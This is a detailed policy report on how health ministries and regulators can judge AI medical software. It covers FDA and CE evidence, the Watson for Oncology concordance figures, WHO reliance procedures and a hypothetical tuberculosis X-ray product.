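Few health AI products have evidence that they improve patient outcomes. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, checked the registry entries by hand and searched for linked publications. They counted a trial's main measure as patient-centred only if it was an outcome such as death, serious illness, hospital admission, quality of life or the ability to function, so accuracy and faster work did not count.

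Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered trial, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a trial with a patient-centred outcome. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 23 took place only in the United States. Radiology, which includes X-ray software, accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

Three is a minimum, because the method misses studies that companies never registered and can miss a trial whose number is absent from the FDA's page. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 trials as prospective, meaning planned before the data were collected, yet their table lists four as retrospective. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so medical devices in general may have the same shortage. Some software, such as a tool that measures the size of a heart chamber, hardly needs a trial that counts deaths. The need is much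 greater for tuberculosis software used to decide who goes home without a laboratory test.

Makers must have clinical evidence to get the CE mark, which permits sale in the European Union, but that evidence is not public, so published papers are often all that an outsider can read. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for papers up to March 2023 on 173 CE-marked products and graded the papers on a six-level scale. Studies at levels 1 and 2 show that the software works and is accurate on its own. Level 3 means that it improves doctors' diagnoses, level 4 that it changes treatment, level 5 that patients fare better, and level 6 that the gain to society justifies the cost.

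Two-thirds of the products had at least one peer-reviewed paper, up from 36 percent of 100 products in 2020. Only 31 percent had evidence above level 2. Of the 421 papers added after the 2020 count, 45 percent were independent of the vendor and 16 percent were prospective. Chest imaging had the most products with higher-level evidence, which is mildly encouraging for a ministry buying X-ray software.

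A newer, narrower review is less encouraging. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 CE-marked products that analyse lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Six had no peer-reviewed evidence. There were 60 studies of the other ten, of which 27 had no vendor involvement, four tested the software prospectively and none measured patient outcomes. The evidence looks similar in pathology, where software examines tissue samples. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* reports that 42 percent of 26 approved products had a peer-reviewed test on outside data.

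Thin evidence is too common to be a sign of a bad product, but it means that a ministry should not assume anyone has already shown that an approved product helps patients. Good trials are feasible. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues point to MASAI and PRAIM, two studies of AI in breast cancer screening that appeared after their cut-off date.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM built Watson for Oncology with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The software used a patient's details to sort possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". It went on sale at the end of 2014, and hospitals in India, China, South Korea and Thailand used it, according to OncLive's *IBM's Watson Gains Commercial Acceptance in US*.

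IBM promoted Watson using *concordance*, the share of cases in which Watson's advice matched the decision of the hospital's own doctors. IBM advertised that Watson agreed with expert physicians around the world in the vast majority of cases, including 96 percent of lung cancer cases at a hospital in Bangalore.

Other hospitals had very different results. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite concordance of 12 percent for gastric cancer in China and 33 percent in Denmark. The Danish pilot had only 31 cases, and an oncologist who took part considered about a third of the advice seriously flawed. The Chinese figure is an outlier. A trial record on the website Syfrah places that study at a hospital in Qingdao. The review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* reports that a second team there found 54.5 percent for the same cancer. That figure includes 11.5 percent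 in which the doctors' choice was only "for consideration".

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and reports an overall result of 81.5 percent on this looser definition, with gastric cancer lowest. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* lists 26 studies, with results from 23 to 96 percent. The studies also used different versions of the software, and many did not report which.

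Simple arithmetic is enough to question some of the figures. The trade news site Fierce Biotech reported 90 percent agreement overall in a study of 638 breast cancer cases in India, with 80 percent for cancers that had not spread and 45 percent for those that had. Every cancer is in one group or the other, so the overall figure cannot be higher than 80 percent unless the figures use different definitions of agreement. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2018), the published article on the study, lists an IBM executive, Andrew Norden, among its authors.

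Part of the disagreement came from where Watson was trained. IBM attributed a 43 percent agreement rate for gastric cancer in South Korea to differences between Korean treatment guidelines and those at Memorial Sloan Kettering, according to pharmaphorum's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors*. Agreement also tended to be lower where hospitals had limited access to the treatments Watson recommended. This matters most in poorer countries, because advice to give a drug is useless if the drug is unavailable.

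In 2018 the medical news site Stat obtained internal documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by IBM's Watson for Oncology. Stat also reported that IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained the system on hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data (Fortune, 2018). No patients were harmed, according to Fortune, and IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date.

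Watson's defenders reasonably reply to the low scores that concordance with local doctors is a poor standard. Concordance is perfect when Watson and the doctors choose the same outdated drug, even though patients suffer, and it falls if Watson recommends a better one. Investigators whose study found that Chinese oncologists agreed with Watson about half the time made this point, The Hospitalist reported, and several of them had ties to IBM. Norden likewise told Fierce Biotech that the Indian study was not designed to show whether the doctors or the machine was right.

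The reply is correct, but it also undercuts IBM's advertising, because 96 percent agreement cannot show that Watson was good if 12 percent does not show that it was bad. WHO's draft for tuberculosis software rules out studies that only measure agreement, because a laboratory test can establish who is ill. No test can quickly show which cancer treatment is best, but there are better study designs than counting agreements. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, oncologists rated pairs of treatments without knowing which came from Watson and which the hospital had given. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) is a later paper from the same hospital, again with IBM employees among its authors. Even blind ratings are opinions, and only following patients for years would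 show which advice kept more of them alive.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also write that Watson had FDA clearance before hospitals abroad adopted it, which is doubtful. The two papers they cite are about concordance, and OncLive reports the opposite order, with a Florida hospital becoming the first commercial user in the United States after the Asian hospitals.

IBM may never have needed FDA clearance for Watson. Until late 2016 the FDA had no guidance on software that advises doctors, and such a product could count as a regulated device or not as a device at all, as Mondaq's *What's the Deal with Watson* explains. A law passed that December exempted software that meets four conditions, which *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* sets out. Among other things, the software must not analyse medical images or make treatment recommendations itself, and doctors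 must be able to review the basis of its advice. Whether Watson qualified is debatable, because it ranked treatments without showing how it weighed the studies behind them. Researchers writing about FDA clearance can get even a famous product's status wrong, so an official should ask every vendor for the clearance number and look it up in the FDA's public database.

### Questions to put to a vendor

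An official can ask all of these without technical training. The answers in the table are invented.

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version are you offering, and which study tested it? | "Version 6.2. The study used 6.0. Here are the changes, and the results of running both on the same images." | "More than fifty publications support our technology." |
| Which hospitals supplied the training images, and which supplied the test images? | Two lists with no hospital in common | "We trained on millions of images from around the world." |
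| Who chose the threshold, and when? | A study plan that names the threshold, dated before the test began | "The software finds the best setting automatically." |
| Which doctors did you compare it with? | Their number, qualifications and years of experience | "It performs at expert level." |
| On which patients does it do worst? | "People who have had tuberculosis before. It clears 45 percent of the healthy ones, against 70 percent of other healthy people." | "We have found no differences between groups." |
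| Which study had the most disappointing result, and may we call that hospital? | A name and a telephone number | "All our customers are satisfied." |
| What happened to the people it flagged? | The number who had a laboratory test and the number who started treatment | "Early detection saves lives." |
| What is your approval number, and for what use? | A number that the official can find in the regulator's own database, with a matching intended use | A logo on a slide |

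"We have no data on that" is often a respectable answer, because a ministry can deal with a gap it knows about. It could, for instance, restrict the software to adults until somebody has tested it on children. A vendor that answers a different question from the one asked is more worrying. Officials should put their questions in writing and keep the replies, so that the ministry can later ask the vendor to repeat its answers in the contract.

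## How reliance works for medicines and what it has achieved

A well-prepared official can spot many weaknesses in a vendor's evidence but cannot audit the company's engineering or rerun its analyses. Small medicines regulators face the same limit, so many rely on larger agencies. Since 1969, WHO has run a scheme in which regulators certify medicines traded internationally. Regulators in Benin, Bolivia and Cameroon, among others, accept these certificates in place of some or all of their own review.

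### Degrees of reliance

WHO's 2021 good reliance practices set out the general principles for both medicines and devices, and IMDRF (2026) has since added a playbook for devices alone. An authority can rely on another's work to different degrees. The table lists them from the most work done at home to the least.

| Degree of reliance | What the relying authority does itself | What it takes from elsewhere |
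|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Reviews the whole file | Another authority's report, to check its own findings against |
| Work-sharing | Reviews one part of the file | Partner authorities' reviews of the other parts |
| Abridged review | Reviews selected data | The findings on everything else |
| Confirmation | Checks that the findings hold for local patients, climate and law | The whole scientific assessment |
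| Recognition | Checks only that the product is the same | The decision itself |

If the Swiss regulator has approved a malaria tablet, a regulator in a hot, humid country can accept the Swiss finding that the tablet cures malaria. The local regulator should still confirm that the tablets remain stable in the local climate and are safe to take with the HIV drugs many local patients use.

Recognition usually needs a binding legal provision. Members of the European Union have had a procedure for recognising each other's approvals since 1995, and Mexico's regulator recognises approvals from certain foreign authorities without requiring them to recognise its own. Lighter forms of reliance have fewer legal requirements. In WHO's view, an agency may interpret its existing powers as allowing reliance unless the law forbids it. For an agency like Zimbabwe's, whose Act has no provision on reliance,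 this could be quicker than amending the Act, though the agency would want the government's lawyers to agree first.

At every degree of reliance, the relying authority stays "independent, responsible and accountable" for its decision. If Zambia's regulator approves a medicine based on a European review and the medicine harms patients in Lusaka, the regulator has to investigate and, if necessary, withdraw it. WHO therefore expects reliance to involve senior staff who can judge foreign findings against local conditions.

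WHO also recommends relying on the original assessment where possible. If country B approves a product because country A did, and country C approves it because B did, the company can truthfully list three approvals even though only one agency assessed the product. Officials reviewing a vendor's market history should ask which regulators did their own assessment.

### Prequalification

WHO began prequalification in 1987 to help UNICEF, the UN children's agency, choose vaccines, according to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026). It added medicines in 2001, starting with HIV drugs. Diagnostic tests followed in 2010, and bed nets and other products against disease-carrying insects came later. By the end of 2025 WHO had listed more than 1,700 products, and it is now extending the programme to tuberculosis X-ray software.

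WHO reviews a company's technical file and, depending on the product, also tests samples and inspects the factory before adding the product to a public list. UN agencies and donors buy from the list, and many governments consult it when they spend their own money. But WHO is not a regulator, so each country still has to register a listed product before it can legally be sold there.

WHO relies on other authorities too. In December 2024 it prequalified a tuberculosis test for the first time, a laboratory test of sputum called Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra. It based its assessment on the manufacturer's information and a review by Singapore's regulator (WHO, 2024). Before WHO shortens its assessment of a diagnostic test in this way, it compares the version the foreign authority approved with the version submitted to WHO. It checks design, intended use, labelling, factory and key suppliers, among other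 things (Sillo, 2024, *Scene Setting*, WHO presentation). If the versions differ substantially, WHO does a full assessment.

### The collaborative registration procedure

National registration used to be slow, even for products that WHO had already examined. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* analysed 205 vaccines and medicines that WHO prequalified between 2009 and 2012. Typically, four to seven years passed between a company's first application to any regulator and registration in the last of 20 sub-Saharan countries. One cause was that each authority repeated technical work that others had already done.

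In June 2012 WHO piloted a way to avoid this. WHO (2016) sets out the following procedure for a prequalified medicine or vaccine.

1. The national authority signs an agreement with WHO and names up to three members of staff, who each sign a confidentiality undertaking.
2. The company applies to the authority for registration, pays the normal fee and submits the same technical file that WHO assessed.
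3. The company gives WHO written consent to share its reports on that product with that country.
4. The authority tells WHO and the company whether it will use the procedure for this application. It is free to decline.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the consent, WHO posts its assessment reports, inspection reports and laboratory results on a restricted website. Only people who need them for this registration may read them.
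6. The authority decides within 90 days, and normally within 60. The count begins once it has both a valid application and the reports, and it pauses while the company answers questions.
7. Within another 30 days the authority reports its decision to WHO, with reasons if it differs from WHO's.

The authority may reject a product that WHO has accepted. WHO (2017) gave regulators a range of options, from recognising WHO's result to organising their own second review. But WHO asks them not to repeat its laboratory tests before registration or reinspect factories that its teams have visited.

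The company's obligations continue after registration. When WHO accepts a change to the product, such as a new manufacturing site, the company has 30 days to submit the change to each country that requires it. If the version registered in a country stops matching the prequalified one, WHO removes that registration from its public list. DCVMN (2021), a network of vaccine makers in developing countries, says that managing these changes "proves challenging" even for medicines.

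A parallel procedure covers products approved by "stringent" regulators, WHO's older term for a group of mostly rich-country agencies. The reference authority and the company supply the reports, and the target is 90 working days. Eight authorities took part as of November 2025, including the European, British, Swiss and Australian ones, according to *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*, a WHO presentation (Roldão Santos, 2025). The US FDA was not among them, although any stringent regulator that can share its reports may join.

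### What the procedure has achieved

*The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030* (Blaschke, Lumpkin and Hartman, 2019) reports 403 registrations by 2018, when the scheme included 36 countries and the Caribbean Community. By the end of 2025 the total had risen to 1,712, and 69 national authorities had joined for medicines and vaccines, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Of the 198 registrations added in 2025, 115 were for prequalified medicines and vaccines, 41 for products approved by stringent regulators, 38 for diagnostic tests and four for insect control products.

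Each registration covers one product in one country, so the 1,712 registrations average about 24 per participating authority. Uganda alone had 3,130 medicines on its register in 2012. Most products that a small regulator handles still reach it by other routes.

Registration under the procedure seems to be much faster than ordinary review, although the evidence is weaker than the official figures suggest. For products approved by stringent regulators, Roldão Santos reports yearly medians of between 76 and 131 working days from 2021 to 2025, or roughly three and a half to six months. These include the company's time as well as the regulator's, so they do not show how often authorities met the 90-day target. By their own estimates, most authorities saved about 180 days compared with their ordinary procedure. But companies choose which products to submit, and they probably choose those with complete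 files and strong demand, which might have moved faster anyway.

WHO's proudest example of reliance is lenacapavir, a drug for preventing HIV. Zambia approved it in November 2025 after 12 working days of review, and Zimbabwe did so after 18. The European Medicines Agency had spent much of the year assessing the drug, after planning with WHO and the company that began in 2024. South Africa's regulator did a full review instead. It received an application in March 2025, reviewed it alongside the European agency and approved the drug at the end of October, a few days before Zambia. Reliance saved Zambia a great deal of work but did not bring approval sooner than South Africa's full review. The company sought approval through the same reliance procedure in eleven African countries, and WHO names six that granted it in 2025.

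Zimbabwe had already used a shortened review for two earlier HIV prevention products, a vaginal ring containing the drug dapivirine and a long-acting injection of cabotegravir. According to *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions*, the country registered both faster than other regulators did.

Registration times for diagnostic tests have improved. In a pilot in six African countries, only two registered the test within 90 days. In 2025 the 38 registrations took 71 days on average, according to Kijo (2025), in *Updates from WHO*. Registration may be delayed because an authority has to wait for the next meeting of its decision-making committee or because a company is slow to supply missing documents, although under the rules the second kind of delay does not count against the regulator.

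The 90 days also cover only the last stage. People commonly say WHO takes two to three years on average to prequalify a diagnostic test, and several interviewees in a study of HIV tests thought it could take much longer.

### HIV tests and the requirements that remained

*Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* (Steuerwald, Blair and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2022 expert meeting, a review of national rules, and interviews with nine organisations, four of them in industry. By December 2024 WHO had prequalified 68 HIV diagnostics, but national requirements still overlapped.

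Makers had to rearrange the same data to fit each country's file format. Tanzania, Kenya and Nigeria were among the countries that reviewed every device, even those with low risk. Some authorities tested every batch of imported kits. Others wanted their own label or a local clinical study, and in Southeast Asia a test approved in one country could need new clinical studies in the next. One interviewee described a country where all the steps could take 36 months. Companies sometimes responded by not applying in small, poor markets.

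These demands can also make a test ineligible for the faster procedure. When WHO decides whether two medicines are the same, it ignores differences in language and package labelling. For diagnostic tests, it requires the same labelling, packaging, instructions and manufacturing site, so a country that insists on a special label may disqualify the product. WHO also added to the duplication. One company reported that WHO inspected two of its factories even though both held international quality certificates.

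Several authors work for companies that make the tests, including Roche and Abbott, and their recommendations would lower those companies' costs. Some of the checks they criticise are reasonable. Heat can ruin a test kit in transit, and WHO accepts batch checks on the highest-risk tests where a country has few other controls. But a requirement to reformat a file does nothing for patients, and signing up to the procedure does not remove it. APACMed (2026), an association of device makers in the Asia-Pacific region, also criticises reliance programmes that measure success by "vanity metrics" such as the number of agreements, rather than by the time saved for patients.

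### The case against depending on others

A country that relies on others' assessments also depends on their priorities. WHO started prequalifying medicines with HIV drugs because donors were paying for the response to that emergency, and many products are still not eligible. Snakebites kill between 80,000 and 140,000 people a year, but WHO began assessing antivenoms only in 2022, and it says no other regulator oversees them. Until then, a small regulator had nobody to rely on for antivenoms. Mateen and colleagues object to the "gatekeeping" in the current system, under which companies can apply only after WHO invites their type of product. The system is also vulnerable to cuts in foreign aid. WHO's regulation department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 after donors cut funding, which affected every country that uses its reports.

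Companies can also keep a medicine from reaching a country through reliance, because the manufacturer has to apply in each country and consent to the sharing of its reports. WHO (2018) leaves that choice to the company.

Reference authorities also judge products for their own patients. A drug whose side effects are acceptable in Sweden, where doctors can order monthly liver tests, may be a poor choice for a clinic without a laboratory. Sillo makes the same point about diagnostic tests, where strict foreign approval may give little assurance in poorer countries. To address this problem, the European Union has a procedure in which its medicines agency assesses products for use outside Europe with experts from WHO and the countries concerned. Lenacapavir went through this procedure, but it is small, and WHO supported only two full assessments under it in 2025.

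The most serious objection to reliance is that staff who always adopt somebody else's assessment get little practice in making their own, and a finance ministry may see no reason to pay for specialists when WHO provides assessments for free. An agency's right to reach a different conclusion is worth little if none of its staff can read a foreign report critically. Mateen and colleagues fear a similar problem with AI, where funding a large WHO programme would take money from regional bodies such as the African Medicines Agency. Their affiliations include that agency, but the trade-off is real when aid budgets are shrinking.

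### Does reliance free staff for other work?

WHO argues that reliance lets agencies move scarce staff to local inspection and safety monitoring, which they have to do in their own countries. Under the procedure, companies still pay the national authority its full fee, so the authority does less work on each file without losing income.

The evidence for what reliance has achieved is suggestive at best. Uganda used to inspect every foreign factory that supplied it. Since 2016 it has reviewed documents instead when the factory is in a country with a well-established regulator, according to *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda*. This saves expensive trips, but only about a fifth of the products on the 2012 register came from countries with such regulators or from members of an international inspection network. About 60 percent of the imports came from India, so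 the change did least for the largest group of suppliers.

There is better evidence that relying on others does not prevent an agency from learning. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community* describes how regulators in Tanzania, Uganda, Kenya and Rwanda have lent staff to WHO's prequalification assessments, and how Ugandan inspectors have worked on its inspections. These staff return home having reviewed files to an international standard. Of the nine African countries whose medicines regulators had reached level 3 by the end of 2025, eight took part in the collaborative procedure. However, most of the continent also took part, including many agencies at level 1. Reliance is therefore compatible with an agency's growth but probably doesn't cause it.

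The registration figures don't measure how staff used the time saved. WHO advises regulators to track whether reliance shifts resources towards higher risks, and a ministry could test this by counting inspections and safety investigations before and after joining. It should also protect the regulator's posts, because a treasury could easily treat a lighter workload as grounds for cutting them.

### The conditions, as a test for software

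Reliance has worked for medicines where the product was identical in both countries, its effect varied little from place to place, and the reference authority could share its report. An official can check whether these conditions hold for an AI product before giving weight to a foreign approval.

For a medicine, WHO requires the product to be identical to the one the foreign authority examined, with the same technical file, manufacturing process, specifications and essential product information. The equivalent for software is the same version, threshold and intended use, working with the same kinds of X-ray machine. The vendor should confirm this in writing and name the version that the foreign authority examined. Keeping products identical across two countries is already difficult for medicines. In pilot schemes that used reliance to approve changes, most approvals came within six months,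 compared with several years under the old route, but a software vendor could release several versions in six months. Mateen and colleagues point out that some regulators now let makers update AI under a plan agreed in advance, so the software in a country's clinics could come to differ from the version on WHO's list without anyone breaking a rule.

An official relying on a foreign assessment of health AI should look for results from several places with different patients and equipment. Even for medicines, whose effects vary less between settings than software performance does, WHO expects regulators to check for differences in climate, patients' other illnesses and the other medicines they take. If the software's sensitivity was 90 percent in four countries, including one with many HIV patients and old X-ray machines, the foreign assessment is useful evidence. If it was 90 percent in one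 teaching hospital and nobody has tried the software anywhere else, the official cannot predict from the approval how it will perform in a district clinic, and the country needs a local test.

A regulator relying on another authority's approval needs to be able to read the assessment report. WHO's 2016 rules excluded from its original procedure the medicines it had prequalified on the basis of a stringent regulator's approval, because WHO had no assessment reports of its own to share. Under the parallel procedure, the reference authority and the company supply the reports. WHO's *Procedure to enable national registration of products prequalified based on SRA approval* (2025) opened the original procedure to these medicines as well in March 2025. Likewise, a regulator that receives a certificate for an AI product without the report cannot tell which version the assessors examined, which patients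 they considered, or what doubts they had. The vendor can consent to the report's release under a confidentiality agreement, as drug companies do.

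## Using a foreign approval for an AI system

In February 2026, IMDRF published a playbook on reliance for medical device regulators. It covers all medical devices and has no separate rules for AI, so a regulator using it for AI software has to add checks on versions, thresholds and updates.

A hypothetical country of 12 million people has a regulator with four device officers. Its tuberculosis programme wants X-ray software for ten mobile vans that stop in villages without a doctor. A foreign company offers LungSort version 5.1, with approvals from Europe, the United States and Singapore.

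### Choosing reference authorities

The playbook has an annex of questions about any authority a regulator might rely on. They cover how the authority classifies devices and enforces its rules, what makers must submit and who assesses it, and how much the authority publishes. Officials can answer most of these from the authority's website. They can also ask to watch its reviewers at work, and they may use one authority for factory inspections and another for product reviews.

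The question about classification matters most for software, because a foreign authority may have let the product onto the market without examining it. In one IMDRF example, a regulator finds that its partner exempts low-risk devices from registration, so it relies on the partner only for higher-risk devices.

WHO's transitional list of device authorities is a good place to start. Its 12 entries are Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and a European network that covers the European Commission and the authorities of 30 countries. WHO built the list from the authorities its prequalification programme already recognised and the members of IMDRF's management committee as of 30 June 2026. Full status will depend on later evaluations (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*).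 The list will expire five years after WHO publishes its guidance on those evaluations.

The list doesn't show whether an authority can review AI well. All 12 entries have the same broad scope, medical devices including diagnostic tests, and none mentions software. WHO still has to agree the precise scope with each authority. An authority could be listed because of decades of work on pacemakers and have no one who can check whether a company's test images overlap with its training images. A regulator that plans to rely on a listed authority should ask it how many AI products it has reviewed and whether it can share an example of a review.

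Several authorities on the list rely on other authorities' reviews, so officials have to ask which of a product's approvals involved an original review. Singapore has a shorter route for devices that one of its reference authorities has approved. Australia accepts approvals from a list of foreign authorities, and Australia and the United Kingdom accept some of each other's certificates. Draft British regulations would also let the country's approved bodies rely on foreign assessments, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). IMDRF advises regulators to decide in advance whether to rely on decisions based on a shortened review.

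All three of LungSort's approvals come from authorities on WHO's list. But when the officers ask, the company admits that Singapore registered the product based on its European certificate, so only two of the approvals involved an original review.

### What a US clearance establishes

Nearly all AI devices on the American market got there through the 510(k) procedure. The maker shows the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker's data must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the old one. The FDA calls this clearance and uses "approval" for the riskiest devices, whose makers must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly.

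An FDA clearance is a comparison with an earlier device, called the predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with something older. If reviewers accepted a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity each time, five generations of products could take sensitivity from 92 percent to 82 without any single step looking alarming. Such a decline is possible but may not be typical, because the FDA can ask for more data at any step. The comparison also rarely includes evidence on patient outcomes, since very few cleared AI devices have had a trial that measured them.

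A US clearance is useful because anyone can look it up in the FDA's public database, which gives the predicate, the cleared use and, in most cases, a summary of the tests. The four officers enter the product's number and find that LungSort is cleared for moving X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of a radiologist's queue. That use has nothing to do with tuberculosis, so they set the clearance aside.

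Some software reaches American hospitals without FDA review, and the agency widened that group in January 2026. Decision support software is exempt from device law if it meets four conditions, the same ones that applied to Watson for Oncology. Tuberculosis X-ray software cannot meet them because it analyses medical images. Another condition is that the software must offer recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision. The FDA used to hold that software giving a single answer failed this condition. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency says it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

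The FDA's examples show which software it now intends to regulate. It does not intend to regulate a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics, unless the program also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection. It intends to regulate a tool that predicts heart trouble within 24 hours, but not one that predicts it at some unspecified future time. National Law Review points out that the FDA deleted time-critical decisions from one of the conditions. The FDA still considers them under another condition, because a doctor in a hurry cannot check the software's reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also concludes that the agency softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach.

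The day after it issued the first version of this guidance, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on clinically evaluating medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The 29 January version still lists an IMDRF document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance among the policies the agency intends to follow.

These changes matter abroad because a vendor of antibiotic software can now truthfully tell a health ministry that its product needs no FDA clearance. An official may find this reassuring, but it means that no FDA reviewer has examined the product. The exemption also assumes that a licensed professional will check the software's advice, which is a poor assumption when the user is a community health worker alone in a village. The FDA has not yet settled its method for generative AI devices. In August it asked the public how it should assess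 them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### What a European certificate establishes

A maker puts the CE mark on a device to declare that it meets European law. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body must first check this claim. Notified bodies are mostly private testing companies, designated by national governments after joint assessments and paid by the makers. They audit the maker's quality system and examine the device's technical file. For the middle risk classes, they may examine the files of only a sample of the maker's products, so a certificate can cover software whose own file the notified body has not studied closely.

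If a notified body was involved in certifying a product, its four-digit number appears beside the letters "CE". If there is no number, the maker certified the product itself. Some software from before the current law is still sold this way, because transitional rules give makers until the end of 2028 to get a notified body's certificate.

The value of the mark may soon change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device laws. The revision would move some software into lower classes that need no notified body, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). Certificates, which now last at most five years, would generally have no expiry date, though notified bodies would still carry out periodic reviews, according to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*.

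The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the member states agreed their own position on 8 December 2026. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warned that the member states' position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. TÜV-Verband represents German testing companies, which earn money from those checks. Still, a country that relies on the CE mark has reason to share the worry, because the mark could come to mean a company's own declaration instead of an outside review. The law is not final, and software that sorts people for a disease as serious as tuberculosis may well stay in a higher risk class.

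The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI in general, adds duties for "high-risk" systems on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk, but the duties will not apply to them until 2 August 2028, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also allows the European Commission to limit these duties where device law already gives equal protection. The Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment, so software moved to a lower class could avoid both the assessment and the high-risk duties. If a vendor advertises compliance with the AI Act in 2026, an official should ask which documents support the claim, because the high-risk duties do not yet bind the device.

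IMDRF expects regulators that rely on foreign approvals to track changes like these. They can do this by recording, for each product, which foreign rules and risk class applied when it was approved. LungSort's mark has a four-digit number and its certificate dates from 2024, so an outside body assessed it under the stricter rules.

### Confirming that it is the same product

The regulator next has to establish that the product offered is the one the foreign reviewers assessed. IMDRF cites the Brazilian regulator's definition, under which the two products must have the same technical specifications, intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process and study results. The definition also mentions chemical and mechanical properties, which don't apply to software. For an AI product, the regulator's officers compare the items below.

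| Item | What the European reviewers assessed | What the company offers the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Patients | People aged 18 and over | People aged 15 and over |
| Setting | Hospitals, where a radiologist looks at every image | Vans, where a clinical officer acts on the score |
| Threshold | 50 | 35 |
| X-ray machine | Fixed machines from three makers | One portable model that runs on batteries |
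| Where the software runs | A server in the hospital | The company's server, over the mobile network |

Almost no AI product would be identical in every respect to the one approved abroad, so the officers need a way to decide which differences matter. APACMed, the device makers' association, published a simple test after a workshop with regulators in December 2025. If a difference changes the basis for the foreign authority's decision, the product needs a local assessment. Otherwise the regulator can rely on that decision and monitor the product after sale. The test is reasonable, though device makers benefit from a generous reading of "the same".

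Moving the software to another server passes the test if the company shows that both servers give identical scores for the same images. The new version might also pass if the company runs it on the original test images and its sensitivity does not fall. The new threshold fails because the software will flag more people at 35 than at 50, so the sensitivity and specificity in the European file no longer apply. The change of setting fails most clearly, because the reviewers assumed a radiologist would catch some of the software's mistakes.

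### Getting the assessment report

IMDRF advises regulators to use public information first, because agreements between authorities to share confidential documents can take a long time to reach, and some reference authorities may be unable to make one. Public information works fairly well for US clearances. In the EU, notified bodies give their assessment reports to the manufacturer but do not publish them, so the quickest route is to ask the manufacturer for its copy under a confidentiality agreement. The regulator can then ask the notified body to confirm that the copy is complete.

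APACMed's workshop paper lists the core information a regulator needs to rely on a foreign approval: a description of the device and its purpose, the labelling, evidence that it meets international standards, a quality certificate and, where available, experience after sale. The list omits the assessment report, although the paper elsewhere treats such reports as useful. An Omani regulator at the workshop warned that asking for too many documents adds work without making devices safer, a fair criticism of many national requirements. For AI, though, the assessment report is usually the most useful document. If a company refuses to share it, the regulator should give the certificate little weight.

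The officers first check LungSort's 60-page report for the patients, the threshold and any doubts the reviewers raised. The company had tested the software in three European hospitals and one in India. The software flagged 30 of the 38 tuberculosis patients who also had HIV, or 79 percent. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 89 percent. The reviewers had noticed this uncertainty and accepted the company's promise of a follow-up study, but the certificate doesn't include either.

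### Listing what differs locally

The last question in IMDRF's annex concerns differences in population, clinical practice and the places where people use the device. Officials who work in an office will miss many of these differences, so the people who run the service should supply the list. The officers spend an afternoon with a van crew and write down the differences the crew describes.

- **Patients.** A third of the country's tuberculosis patients have HIV. Many former miners have scarred lungs.
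- **Equipment.** The portable machine produces fainter images when its battery runs low.
- **Staff.** Each van has one clinical officer, with two days of training on the software and nobody to ask for a second opinion.
- **Connectivity.** The mobile signal fails on about half the routes.

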